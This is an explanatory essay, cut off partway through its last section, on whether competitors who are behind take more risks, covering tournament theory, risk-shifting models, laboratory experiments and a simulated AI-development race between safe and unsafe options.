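# Do competitors who are behind take more risks? Evidence from tournaments, markets and AI development

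## Why a competitor who is behind might gamble

When a contest mainly rewards the winner, a competitor who is behind can have more reason than the leader to take risks. If losing narrowly and losing heavily pay the same, a failed gamble leaves the loser little worse off, while a successful one may win the contest. One example is the "Hail Mary", the long, desperate pass a losing American football team throws in the last seconds. Economists have looked for the same behaviour among fund managers, weightlifters and chicken farmers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a related argument, common in debates about artificial intelligence, that competitive pressure makes developers less careful about safety. A further claim is that developers behind the frontier, meaning the capability level of the best AI models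 at a given time, are the most likely to be careless. The reasoning above does not settle whether this is true.

### Contests that pay by rank

Economists call a contest a *tournament* when rewards depend on how competitors rank against each other rather than on their absolute performance. Besides sporting contests, this includes employees competing for promotion, mutual funds competing for investors' money and companies racing for a patent (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012, *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*). A competitor's position partway through is its *interim rank*. The leader is whoever is ahead at that point, and anyone behind is a trailing competitor.

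The economic theory of rank-based pay goes back to Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). One puzzle they addressed was why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. They argued that the president's salary works as a prize, which gives everyone lower down a reason to work hard for years in the hope of winning it.

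In their model two workers each produce an output that is partly skill, which they can raise at a cost, and partly luck. The worker with the higher output gets a large fixed prize, W₁, and the other gets a smaller one, W₂. The margin of victory makes no difference to either payment. When the two are equally able, each invests in skill up to the point where

marginal cost of skill = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

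Here g(0) measures how likely luck alone is to leave the two competitors almost level. They work harder when the gap between the prizes is bigger. They work less when luck plays a bigger role, because near-ties become rarer and a little extra skill is less likely to decide the result.

Lazear and Rosen's model explains effort but leaves out gambling. Its workers make their choices before the contest starts, so nobody is ever behind, and a footnote specifies that they have no control over how much their luck varies. To explain why a trailing competitor might gamble, a model has to let someone fall behind during the contest and then choose how much risk to take.

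The incentive to gamble also depends on prizes that fall steeply below the top. A *winner-take-all* tournament is one in which first place gets all or nearly all of the reward. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, use the term a little more loosely, for contests in which relatively few winners receive relatively large awards. They find that the riskier performance is better when fewer than half of the contestants can win, even for someone who is not behind, and that the safer one is better when more than half can win. If ten equal rivals compete for a single prize, for example, an average performance loses, so everyone starts out below the score they will probably need.

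### A ten-point deficit

Suppose a competitor trails an opponent by 10 points partway through a contest. Let the swing be the number of points the competitor gains on the opponent by the end, which is negative if the competitor falls further behind. The competitor wins if the swing exceeds 10. Suppose also that the two are equally good from here on, so the swing averages zero, and that it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

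*Variance* measures how widely the possible results of a choice spread around their average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is measured in points. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average.

| Standard deviation of the swing | Average swing | Trailing competitor wins | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
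| 10 points | 0 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 20 points | 0 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 20 points | −5 | 22.7% | 77.3% |

If the standard deviation is 5 points, a competitor who is 10 points behind must do two standard deviations better than average to catch up, which rarely happens. If a riskier strategy raises the standard deviation to 20 points, half a standard deviation is enough.

The gamble in the last row lowers the trailing competitor's average result by 5 points, so a competitor who takes it will lose by more on average. Someone paid by the point should refuse it, but someone paid only for winning should prefer it to both of the narrower spreads, because it gives a 22.7% chance of winning, compared with 15.9% for the standard deviation of 10 and 2.3% for the standard deviation of 5. The gamble could lower the average result by 10 points before it gave a worse chance of winning than the standard deviation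 of 10, and by 30 points before it gave a worse chance than the standard deviation of 5.

Economists call this kind of choice *risk-shifting*, which means taking a riskier course because a larger loss would be no worse for the chooser than a smaller one, as in the ten-point example, or because someone else would bear much of the loss. In a company with limited liability, for example, the owners can lose no more than they put in, so lenders bear losses beyond that.

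As the standard deviation rises from 5 to 20, the leader's chance of winning falls from 97.7% to 69.1%, even though the lead stays the same. A leader therefore has a reason to give up some of the lead to reduce variability. If the standard deviation is 20 and a cautious tactic would halve it but shrink the lead by 4 points, the tactic raises the leader's chance from 69.1% to 72.6%. In *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) recommend, for a range of contests, maximising variability in a weak position and minimising it in a strong one, though a moderate amount is sometimes best for a contestant who is neither very weak nor very strong.

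Widening the bell curve never makes the trailing competitor the favourite. A standard deviation of 100 gives a 46.0% chance of winning, and one of 1,000 gives 49.6%. Half of all swings go the wrong way, and some of the rest are too small to close the gap, so the chance stays below 50%. To get above that, the trailing competitor has to become better on average, which more variance cannot achieve.

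This ceiling depends on the symmetry of the bell curve. A lopsided gamble might gain 11 points nine times in ten and lose 99 points the tenth time, so that its average is zero and its standard deviation is 33. It would give the trailing competitor a 90% chance of winning, compared with 38% for a bell curve with the same standard deviation. The chance is higher because the gamble's losses are concentrated in one rare, very large loss. This makes it attractive in a tournament that ignores the margin of defeat.

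Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, puts the bell-curve case into a general rule. A team's chance of winning rises with

Z = (μ − μ_opp) / √(σ² + σ_opp²)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of its own score over the rest of the game, adjusted for any lead or deficit, and the subscript marks its opponent's. For a team that is behind, the top of the fraction is negative, so a larger bottom brings Z closer to zero and improves the odds. Skinner works through a basketball team that makes half of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, against a slightly better opponent. Taking only three-pointers costs the team 10% of its expected score and raises the variance of that score by 90%. The trade becomes worthwhile once the deficit exceeds about 0.39 points for each possession left, or roughly 8 points with 20 possessions to go. The time remaining matters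 because a difference in average scoring adds up in proportion to the number of plays, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Early in a long contest, playing better usually counts for more than playing wildly.

The bell curve is an approximation, and it can mislead when few plays remain. Skinner and Goldman (2015), in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball*, imagine a contest of ten shots against a friend. The shooter makes 60% of free throws, worth 2 points each in this game, and 40% of long shots, worth 3. Either choice averages 12 points, but the standard deviation is 3.1 for free throws and 4.65 for long shots. If the friend is certain to score 17, the long shots win about 17% of the time and the free throws about 5%. If the friend is certain to score 7, the free throws win 95% of the time and the long shots 83%. But if the friend is certain to score 15,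 one of the paper's own examples, the two choices give almost the same chance of an outright win, because scores can only move in steps of 2 or 3. The long shots are better in that case only if a tie is worth something. Skinner likewise finds the bell-curve rule less accurate for the Hail Mary, since a team throwing one usually needs to complete only a single pass.

### Trying harder, gambling and giving up

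A competitor who is behind can choose a riskier method, but can also work harder, which raises the average result, or give up, which saves the effort and money that continuing would take. In some models, such as the one in *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025), contestants decide separately how hard to work and how the chance element in their output is distributed.

An observer can easily confuse these responses. In the ten-point example with a standard deviation of 5, working hard enough to gain 5 points raises the chance of winning from 2.3% to 15.9%. Doubling the standard deviation instead has the same effect. An observer who sees a comeback therefore can't tell whether the winner worked harder or took more risk. Likewise, a scatter of good and bad results among trailing competitors could mean that they gambled, or that some worked harder while others stopped trying.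 Genakos and Pagliero chose weightlifting partly for this reason. Lifters must announce each weight before attempting it, so researchers can observe the risk they meant to take separately from how well they performed.

A trailing competitor who would otherwise quit may stay in if a riskier method is available. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and continuing costs 10. With a standard deviation of 5, the competitor's chance of winning is worth only 2.3, so quitting is better. If a riskier method raises the standard deviation to 10, the chance of winning is worth 15.9, so continuing is better.

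*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models a winner-take-all race between two competitors, who each pay a running cost to stay in. Each can advance at a steady pace or make a risky move whose progress is uncertain, and the leader may win at any moment. In the model's equilibrium, the follower makes the risky move for as long as it stays in the race, however poor the average return, and drops out once the gap passes a certain size. The leader plays safe if the risky move is no faster on average. The follower stays in at a larger gap if the prize is larger relative to the running cost, and leaves sooner if the gamble is worse. If the risky move had no uncertainty, the follower would quit as soon as it fell even slightly behind.

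In this model, trailing competitors stay in the contest only because they can gamble. Those slightly behind gamble, but those far behind quit, so risk-taking does not rise steadily with the size of the gap. Economists call the tendency to reduce effort or quit when far behind the *discouragement effect*, and have long studied it in patent races. Anyone testing whether trailing competitors gamble therefore has to consider how far behind they were.

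### Wider spreads and accidents

So far, "risk" has meant the spread of competitive results. In ordinary speech, it usually means the possibility that something bad will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes these two usages. One common technical meaning is the probability of an unwanted event, such as a disease or a death. In the 1950s, economists who study investments instead adopted the standard deviation or variance of returns, and by that measure an unexpected gain adds to risk as much as an unexpected loss does. March and Shapira (1987) conclude in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* that the way managers take risks is also somewhat different from weighing an average against a variance.

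*Cutting safety corners* means reducing precautions to gain speed or save money, which raises the chance of an accident. It differs from the basketball team's long shots in two ways. First, it makes a competitor faster on average, so it is useful to a leader as well. Second, an accident may hurt people outside the contest who never agreed to the danger, while missed long shots harm only the team's own prospects.

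Both differences change the incentives. In the earlier example, with a ten-point gap and a standard deviation of 10, suppose one competitor gains 5 points by skipping some safety testing, at a 10% risk of an accident, while the rival does all of its testing. If an accident means losing the contest, skipping the testing raises the trailing competitor's chance of winning from 15.9% to 27.8%. If the leader skipped it instead, its chance would stay at about 84%. The leader has more to lose from an accident, so only the trailing competitor has a clear reason to skip the testing.

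Suppose that the accident injures bystanders and that nobody makes the competitor pay for it. The trailing competitor's chance of winning rises to 30.9%, but the leader's would rise too, from 84.1% to 93.3%. Both therefore have a reason to cut corners, though the trailing competitor's is stronger. These incentives depend heavily on who bears the harm from an accident, which the theory of spreads does not cover.

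Evidence that trailing competitors accept a wider spread of results may not apply to accidents. A trailing fund manager who buys volatile shares has not shown a willingness to endanger strangers. One older survey suggests that people treat the prospect of disaster differently from smaller losses. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (1980) found that 71% of 224 managers were risk-seeking when returns fell below their target and the possible losses were bearable. Of the 75 managers who were also presented with ruinous losses, 64% switched to avoiding risk. Managers have reason to fear that kind of ruin, though, so the result is little guide to how they would treat a disaster that fell on someone else.

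The AI-race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han comes closer to the question of safety. Players chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that could cause a setback. Their attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who would choose the unsafe option. In an unplanned analysis, players who were behind were more likely to choose it. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so no player had to decide whether to endanger an outsider.

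## What tournament theory predicts, and when the prediction reverses

The ten-point example ended after a single decision, but many contests have no fixed end. Rival manufacturers, for instance, earn money every year according to whose product is better, and each year's competition starts from the gap left by the year before. If a firm gambles, the result changes the gap it starts from in the next year.

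Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, credit Bronars (1986) with the first tournament model in which players explicitly choose their risk. In that model, a trailing player tends to choose high risk to catch up, and a leader prefers low risk to protect the lead. Later models of long races mostly predict the same behavior, at least when the gap is large. Models that also let players choose how hard to work often predict something different.

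### A race up a ladder

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms climbing a ladder of product quality. In each period, both firms spend the same fixed research budget, and each chooses one of two research paths, a or b. Path a lifts a firm by one rung with probability α, and path b does so with probability β. The firms' results are independent unless they choose the same path, in which case they succeed or fail together. In Cabral's example, two laboratories are looking for a better superconductor, and a given ceramic either works or doesn't, whichever laboratory tries it.

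Let s be the gap in rungs. In each period, the player who is s rungs ahead earns p(s) and the one behind earns p(−s). These payoffs lie between 0 and 1, rise with a player's position, and always add up to 1. Beyond some lead, which Cabral writes as s̄, the leader takes everything, so p(s) = 1 and a longer lead doesn't increase the payoff.

The players weight the next period relative to the current one by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. The value of being s rungs ahead, v(s), is the weighted average of the payoffs a player in that position can expect from now on.

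Take first the case where the two paths are equally promising, so that α = β. The gap then changes only if the players choose different paths and exactly one of them succeeds. The leader succeeds alone with probability α(1 − α), and so does the trailing player. In any period, therefore, the gap widens by one rung with probability φ and narrows by one rung with the same probability, where

φ = α(1 − α) × (probability that the two choose different paths)

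With the remaining probability, 1 − 2φ, the gap stays the same. The value of being s rungs ahead is this period's payoff plus the average value of next period's position, each with its weight:

v(s) = (1 − δ)p(s) + δ[φv(s−1) + φv(s+1) + (1 − 2φ)v(s)]

Moving every v term to the left, except for one (1 − δ)v(s), gives

2φδ[v(s) − ½v(s−1) − ½v(s+1)] = (1 − δ)[p(s) − v(s)]

and dividing by 2φδ gives Cabral's equation:

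v(s) − ½v(s−1) − ½v(s+1) = (1 − δ)/(2φδ) × (p(s) − v(s))

The left side is the value of staying put minus the value of an even bet between losing a rung and gaining one. The fraction on the right is positive, so the sign depends on whether the player currently earns more or less than the long-run average. A leader more than s̄ rungs ahead earns 1, the most anyone can earn, but its v(s) is below 1 because the lead may one day disappear. The right side is therefore positive, and the leader would rather stay put than take the bet. This makes the leader's value curve concave, meaning that each further rung adds less than the one before. Since the two players' values add up to 1, the trailing player's curve is the mirror image, so it is convex and the trailing player would rather take the bet.

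To illustrate the asymmetry, suppose that each path succeeds half the time, δ is 0.9, and whoever is ahead takes the whole payoff, however small the lead. If each player picks between the paths at random, φ is 1/8. Being level is then worth 0.50, being one rung ahead 0.80, two rungs 0.92 and three rungs 0.97. A player two rungs ahead would lose 0.12 by slipping back a rung and gain only 0.05 by moving up one. A player two rungs behind would gain 0.12 by closing the gap by a rung and lose only 0.05 by falling another rung behind.

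So the leader wants the gap to move as little as possible, and the trailing firm wants it to move as much as possible. Each can affect the gap only through its choice of path. Two firms on the same path move together, so the leader does best by copying the trailing firm, and the trailing firm does best by choosing a different path. This is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. A predictable player loses, so in equilibrium both firms choose each path half the time.

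Both research paths have the same chance of success here, so the trailing firm's project is no riskier on its own than the leader's. The trailing firm can still gamble by choosing a different path from the leader, because that makes the gap between them more variable.

The proof requires a lead longer than s̄, but Cabral shows that very patient players behave this way at any lead, provided the leader's payoff is always above ½. Over a long enough horizon the lead changes hands, so every position is worth about ½. A player who is ahead therefore earns more than their long-run average and has a reason to keep things as they are.

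### Choosing a worse path to be different

Cabral's second result is that in equilibrium, when path a is slightly better than path b, the leader chooses a more than half the time but the trailing firm chooses it less than half the time.

Both players are drawn to path a because it has better odds. But the trailing player also wants to avoid the leader, who is now more often on path a. These two incentives must balance exactly, because otherwise the trailing player would always choose the same path and the leader could copy it. The leader faces a similar trade-off between the better odds on path a and the chance to copy the trailing player, who is more often on path b.

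The average change in the gap each period is

(α − β) × (leader's probability of choosing a − trailing player's probability of choosing a)

Both terms are positive, so the trailing player tends to fall further behind. Economists call this *increasing dominance*. Most earlier explanations attributed it to greater effort by leaders, who have reason to try harder if the two firms' total profits are larger when they are far apart. Cabral held both effort and total payoffs constant, so neither could be the cause. The trailing player accepts less expected progress to make its results independent of the leader's.

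The effect can be very small. If α is 0.51 and β is 0.49 in the numerical example, a leader two rungs ahead chooses the better path about 55% of the time and the trailing player about 45%. The gap then widens by an average of only 0.002 rungs per period. But if path a is much better than path b, both players take it and the gap stops changing. Cabral notes that a small gap can even tend to shrink if the players care little about the future and the payoff curve is convex.

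If trailing firms make less progress on average, they may be less capable or may have stopped trying. They may also be taking risks that lower their average progress but improve their chance of overtaking the leader.

### When both players gamble

In the ladder race, players choose between paths, and extra variance is a by-product. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) lets players choose variance directly, by picking a low-variance or high-variance way to progress. It gives sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in which the leader plays safe and the trailing player takes the risk. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* reaches a similar result for two firms in a two-stage patent race.

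In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson (2004) model the gap between players as changing continuously. The players' choices affect how widely the gap varies but not its average. Patient players again play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both players take risks while neither is far ahead, and one player then quickly becomes dominant.

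Competitors may both gamble in this way if a close race is bad for both of them. Two evenly matched firms, for example, might cut prices until neither earns much, and each might then accept an even chance of becoming the dominant firm or the minor one. In such a market, a firm slightly ahead would take as much risk as the firm slightly behind. The players in the ladder race could never both want to gamble, because whatever one gains the other loses.

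A leader may also take risks to make a rival quit. In Liu's race model, where players can drop out, the leader does this if the follower is close to quitting and the risky move is a little faster on average than the safe one.

Tsetlin and colleagues studied contests that end after a set number of rounds, with and without handicaps. They advise contestants in a weak position to maximise variability, whether the weakness comes from poor results in earlier rounds or existed before the contest began, because of low average ability or a handicap.

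Having several rounds can also make moderate variability the best choice. Suppose a contestant starts level with a rival who cannot respond, and two rounds remain. Each round changes the score gap by an amount that averages zero, and the contestant can set the standard deviation of that change anywhere between 5 and 20 points. In the last round, the best choice is 20 if behind and 5 if ahead. In the first round, a standard deviation of either 5 or 20 gives a 58.6% chance of winning overall, while 10 gives 60.2%. With only one round, every choice would give 50%. Too little variability in the first round is unlikely to produce a lead large enough to protect, and too much can produce a deficit that is hard to recover from.

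### Taking risks to avoid work

Most of these models leave out effort or hold it fixed. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) adds a choice of risk to Lazear and Rosen's model of promotion. In the only equilibrium, every contestant takes too much risk and works too little, even though nobody is behind.

This follows from Lazear and Rosen's formula, in which the marginal cost of effort is proportional to g(0), the likelihood of a near-tie. On a bell curve, doubling the standard deviation halves g(0). If the marginal cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, both contestants work half as hard, and their effort costs them a quarter as much. Each still wins half the time, so both are better off and only the employer loses. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, compares this to implicit collusion, because by adding noise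 to the contest, the contestants in effect agree not to work hard.

The result follows from assuming that the contestants are identical, so extra risk cannot change anyone's chance of winning, and that nothing limits how much risk they can take. According to Kräkel, Hvide's numerical example with unequal contestants partly restores the usual pattern. Both contestants choose high risk if the difference between them is small, but if it is large, the favourite (the one more likely to win) chooses low risk and the underdog chooses high risk. As a remedy, Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the most moderate output, which can sustain low risk and high effort.

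When contestants adjust their effort to the risk taken, a contestant deciding how much risk to take has to consider how that choice will change the chance of winning and how hard both sides will work. Kräkel calls these the likelihood effect and the effort effect, and they can favor opposite choices.

Kräkel and Sliwka (2004), whose model Kräkel summarises, gave one contestant a head start. In equilibrium both work equally hard, so the head start stays the same size whatever the level of risk. The likelihood effect is therefore the usual one, in which low risk favours the leader and high risk favours the trailing contestant. The effort effect depends on the size of the lead. In the ten-point example, raising the standard deviation from 5 to 20 makes a near-tie about 63% more likely. Effort is then more likely to decide the result, so both contestants have to work harder. With a lead of only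 2 points, the same increase in risk makes a near-tie about 73% less likely, and both can ease off. A contestant who is far behind may therefore hesitate to gamble, because it would mean having to work harder, even though it would improve the odds of winning.

In Kräkel's own model, nobody has a head start, but the prize is worth more to one contestant than to the other, perhaps because the other has a good job offer elsewhere. The contestant who values it more works harder and becomes the favourite. Both contestants choose how much risk to take, observe the total risk and then decide how hard to work.

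If the two competitors value the prize very differently, the underdog hardly tries, so the favourite doesn't need to try very hard either. Extra risk brings the underdog back into contention, and both work harder. For a broad class of cost functions, the gap between their efforts is a fixed fraction of the favourite's effort, so it grows as the favourite works harder. If the gap grows enough, extra risk raises the favourite's chance of winning. The underdog then wants low risk to improve its odds and the favourite wants high risk, which is the reverse of their usual preferences.

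This reversal can happen only if the extra risk changes the bell curve's shape and not just its width, for instance by moving results out of the middle without fattening the far ends. Both sides work harder only if luck becomes more likely to offset the difference in their efforts almost exactly. On a bell curve that has only been stretched, that requires the difference to have shrunk relative to the standard deviation, which lowers the favourite's chance of winning.

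The amount of risk contestants can take also has to be limited. When Kräkel lets them choose any amount, the underdog can always do at least as well by choosing infinite risk, which turns the contest into a coin toss, so neither contestant makes any effort. Under one common description of risk aversion, the more risk-averse contestant values the prize less, and so becomes the underdog and chooses infinite risk.

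The underdog in Kräkel's model has less to gain from winning but is not behind on points. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about a competitor who trails on points but wants the prize as much as the leader does. Kräkel and Sliwka's model is closer to that case. In it, a gamble still improves the trailing competitor's odds of winning, but the effort required by the harder contest that follows may deter them from gambling.

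Overconfidence can also change the outcome. Jacober and Santos-Pinto modelled two equally able contestants, as Hvide did, but assumed that each overestimates their own ability. Each then believes they are the favourite and sees low risk as a way to protect their advantage. If the overconfidence is strong enough, both choose low risk. They may also work harder than contestants who judge their ability accurately, though extreme overconfidence makes them complacent.

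### Putting a floor under losses

In Hvide's model, contestants can gamble without limit. In a 2022 version of their paper, Kim and colleagues asked what happens if nobody's output can fall below a set minimum. They compare this minimum to a stop-loss, an investor's instruction to sell before losses grow any larger. Each contestant chooses an effort x and can then add any fair gamble (one that averages zero), as long as output can't fall below the minimum.

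To see why a floor matters, suppose first that there isn't one, and that a rival's output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A contestant who does no work could take a gamble that gains 1 point 99 times in 100 and loses 99 points the other time. The gamble is fair because, as with the lopsided gamble in the ten-point example, one rare and enormous loss offsets the frequent small gains. It wins the contest 99% of the time.

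A floor at zero rules this out. A contestant whose effort is worth 0.25 can beat the same rival at most 25% of the time, whatever gamble they choose. Raising that value to 0.26 raises the limit to 26%, so extra effort again improves their best possible chance of winning.

With n identical contestants, a prize worth 1 and an effort cost c(x) that rises ever more steeply, the equilibrium effort satisfies

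(x − floor) × c′(x) = 1/n

where c′(x) is the marginal cost of effort. For two contestants and a cost of x², this gives the following results.

| Floor on output | Effort | Range of possible outputs | Each contestant's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.02 | −10 to 10.05 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.21 | −1 to 1.41 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.35 to 1.06 | 0 |

As the floor drops, effort approaches zero and the model reproduces Hvide's result. As it rises, the range of outputs narrows and effort increases, until the contestants gain nothing from taking part. But the organiser must be able to enforce the floor. Kim and colleagues also considered a rule that lets contestants fall below a minimum standard but denies them the prize if they do. That rule reduces effort, and a higher standard reduces it more.

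Nobody is behind in this model either, but the same arithmetic applies to a trailing competitor, whose chance of winning by gambling depends partly on how low output can fall. If output can't go below zero, someone whose expected output is 2 and who needs 10 to win can get there at most 20% of the time with a fair gamble. If output can fall to −10, the limit is 60%.

### What the prediction needs

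The claim that trailing competitors take more risk than leaders is safest when five conditions hold.

- The prize depends steeply on rank, and beyond some point a longer lead earns nothing extra. If each rung of Cabral's ladder always added the same amount, neither player would care how much the gap moved. Kim and colleagues cite two studies, by Fang and Noe (2022) and by Ke and colleagues (2021), which find that more equal prizes reduce risk-taking. Flattening the prizes may have a cost, however. In a 2025 version of their own model, Kim and colleagues find that giving everything to the winner produces the most effort under a wide variety of cost functions.

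- Competitors can see the gap. A firm that wrongly believes it is ahead will protect a lead it doesn't have, and one that cannot observe its rivals' progress has no deficit to respond to.

- The gamble costs little on average. Cabral's trailing player accepts a slightly worse research path but not a much worse one. Liu's follower is an exception and will take a gamble with any average return, because against a leader who plays safe, its own safe move would leave it just as far behind.

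- Finishing further back brings little extra punishment. Gilpatric (2009), as Kim and colleagues describe the model, showed that an organiser can control both effort and risk by combining a reward for the top performers with a penalty for the worst, at least when extra variance is costly to the contestants.

- There are few competitors, ideally two. Cabral compares the ladder race to sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader can "cover" the other by copying its moves. In a larger fleet it cannot copy everyone, and the best strategy is much harder to work out. A large field competing for a single prize also gives everyone a reason to gamble, as Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler found, so a competitor's position partway through may make less difference to the risks it takes.

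## Laboratory experiments, including a simulated AI race

Outside the laboratory, competitors who are behind are often also weaker, poorer or worse managed, and any of these could explain why they take risks. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the prizes and giving one player a lead at random. Researchers can't do this with real companies, so experiments are the cleanest test of the theory, though on a very small scale.

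### Changing the prizes

If unequal prizes encourage gambling, players should spread their possible scores more widely as the prizes become more unequal. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Winning ways* with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each player placed 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, on scores from 0 to 50, with an average of at most 9. A player could put every marker on 9 and take no risk, or accept a greater chance of a low score to gain some chance of a high one. The computer drew a score for each player from these odds, ranked the group and awarded the prizes. Each student played 20 rounds with the same group and the same prizes.

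Five of the seven versions had four players and prizes that added up to 400 units.

| Prizes, lowest to highest | Predicted standard deviation of scores | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The winner-take-all version produced a spread more than twice as wide as the version in which only the last-placed player lost out. The effects of smaller changes in the prizes are less certain, since the second and third rows do not differ significantly, and neither do the fourth and fifth.

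Players also took more risk when more of them competed for a single top prize. The standard deviation was 6.2 with two players and 9.2 with four. But when Fang and colleagues tripled the two-player contest to six players and three top prizes, the spread did not grow as their model predicted.

In the version that punished only last place, players tended to choose a good chance of scoring slightly above 9 and a small chance of scoring far below it, like the lopsided gamble in the ten-point example. Their overall spread was narrow, so standard deviation alone would not reveal the risk of a very low score. That risk matters if the rare bad result is an accident.

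All the players started level, so the experiment supports the claim about prizes and leaves the claim about position untested.

### The same gamble without a rival

People may also gamble because they enjoy it. To test for this, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, gave 240 students at Maastricht University the same gamble ten times against a rival and ten times alone. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 every quarter of a second, for up to 90 seconds. It was more likely to fall than to rise. The student could stop it at any moment, and it stopped automatically at zero. In the contest, the student with the higher final number won €1.50, and neither could see the other's number until the round ended. A student playing alone won the same prize with a probability equal to the final number divided by 30, so stopping immediately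 gave a 50% chance.

A player interested only in winning would often gamble in the contest but never alone. Suppose the rival stops immediately and each movement has a 47% chance of being upward. A player who waits until the number reaches either 16 or zero will win about 87% of the time, because the number is much more likely to rise slightly than to fall to zero. For a player alone, a small gain is worth little and waiting lowers the average chance of winning, so the best choice is to stop at once.

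The students behaved differently. The table shows how often they let the number run instead of stopping it at the start, as a share of their decisions in the last five rounds of each task.

| Chance that each movement is upward | Against a rival | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| 47% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| 33.75% | 26.2% | 36.2% |

None of the three differences is statistically significant. Gambling alone also reduced the chance of winning. In the 47% version, the students' numbers ended at 12.7 on average, which cut their chance from 50% to about 42% at most.

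The contest may still have had an effect. In the 47% version, students who played against a rival first gambled 12.5 percentage points more often in the contest than they later did alone. Those who began alone showed no such increase. When the number fell fastest, students learned to stop sooner, and after allowing for this, Embrey and colleagues found less gambling in the contest than alone. They suggest that competition displaced some of the enjoyment. They also describe an experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy (2017) in which taking no risk was always best, yet players took more risk as the tournament became more competitive.

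Competition can therefore increase gambling, but a gamble made during a contest is poor evidence that the contest caused it. Researchers need to know what the same people would do without a rival, and studies of real markets rarely have that comparison.

### Giving one player a lead

Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied position more directly. Two players chose at the same time between a safe strategy and a risky one, and one of them could have a lead. The model covered every degree of correlation between the players' risky results, or how much they tended to rise and fall together.

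A leader can protect a lead by copying a trailing player's gamble only if their results are correlated enough. Suppose a player is 10 points behind, the safe strategy gives a certain score, and the risky one has the same average with a standard deviation of 10. If only the trailing player gambles, that player wins 15.9% of the time. If the leader gambles too and the results are unrelated, the trailing player's chance rises to 24.0%, so the leader should play safe. But if the correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both are fund managers buying similar shares, the trailing player's chance falls to 5.7%, so the leader should gamble whenever the trailing player does. In this example, copying the gamble helps the leader only when the correlation is above 0.5.

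Above that point, the trailing player no longer wants to be predictable. This is the same game of matching pennies that Cabral found in research races, and with a correlation of 0.8 each player's best strategy is to gamble about 61% of the time. Counting gambles would therefore show no difference between the leader and the trailing player, even though their aims are exactly opposed. If a study of a real market finds no difference, the competitors' risks may be closely correlated.

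Nieken and Sliwka found that people in the experiment mostly behaved as the model predicted. Embrey and colleagues summarise the result as a tendency for the player behind to take more risk. They also describe a 2014 investment experiment by Dijk and colleagues, in which students who were behind chose assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those ahead chose assets with a small chance of a large loss. However, riskier investments also paid more on average, which gave everyone another reason to choose them.

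Players followed the theory less closely in Ostler's (2013) *Essays on Strategic Risk Taking Under Competition*, which varied the numbers of players and winners and gave some players an advantage or a disadvantage. Most departed from the recommended level of risk, although all of them would have done better by following the theory. Players with stronger quantitative skills came closer to it, as did those who were less averse to risk.

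### Stopping too soon

In some races, people take too little risk. *Hold or roll* (Seale, Stein and Rapoport, 2014) studies contests in which a player can "hold", keeping their gains from the current turn and passing the initiative to the rival, or "roll", trying to gain more at the risk of a temporary setback.

In a simple dice game, players choose after each roll whether to save the turn's points or roll again. Each roll adds its score to the turn's total, but a 1 wipes out that total and ends the turn. When the total is 20, the average gain from another roll equals the average loss, so a player trying to collect as many points as possible should be indifferent. But if the rival is certain to win on the next turn, points saved for later are worthless, and the player should keep rolling until reaching the target.

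In three experiments, players held more often than in the model's equilibrium. The bias became much smaller when they had to commit in advance to how long they would keep taking the risk.

That may help to explain why the Maastricht students erred in the opposite direction. Their gamble continued until they stopped it, whereas a player deciding whether to roll has to choose each new risk. If so, what looks like an appetite for risk depends partly on which option requires action. The bias towards holding suggests that people may gamble much less than they should given their chances, even when they are behind, though trailing players could still have gambled more than leaders did.

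### A race between safe and unsafe development

In all these experiments, the worst outcome was a low score. Fernández Domingos and Han added the risk of a setback in their AI-race experiment, published in July 2026. They paired people online and asked each to act as a company racing for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned a player more in that round, whatever the rival chose. The table shows a player's earnings for the round.

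| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

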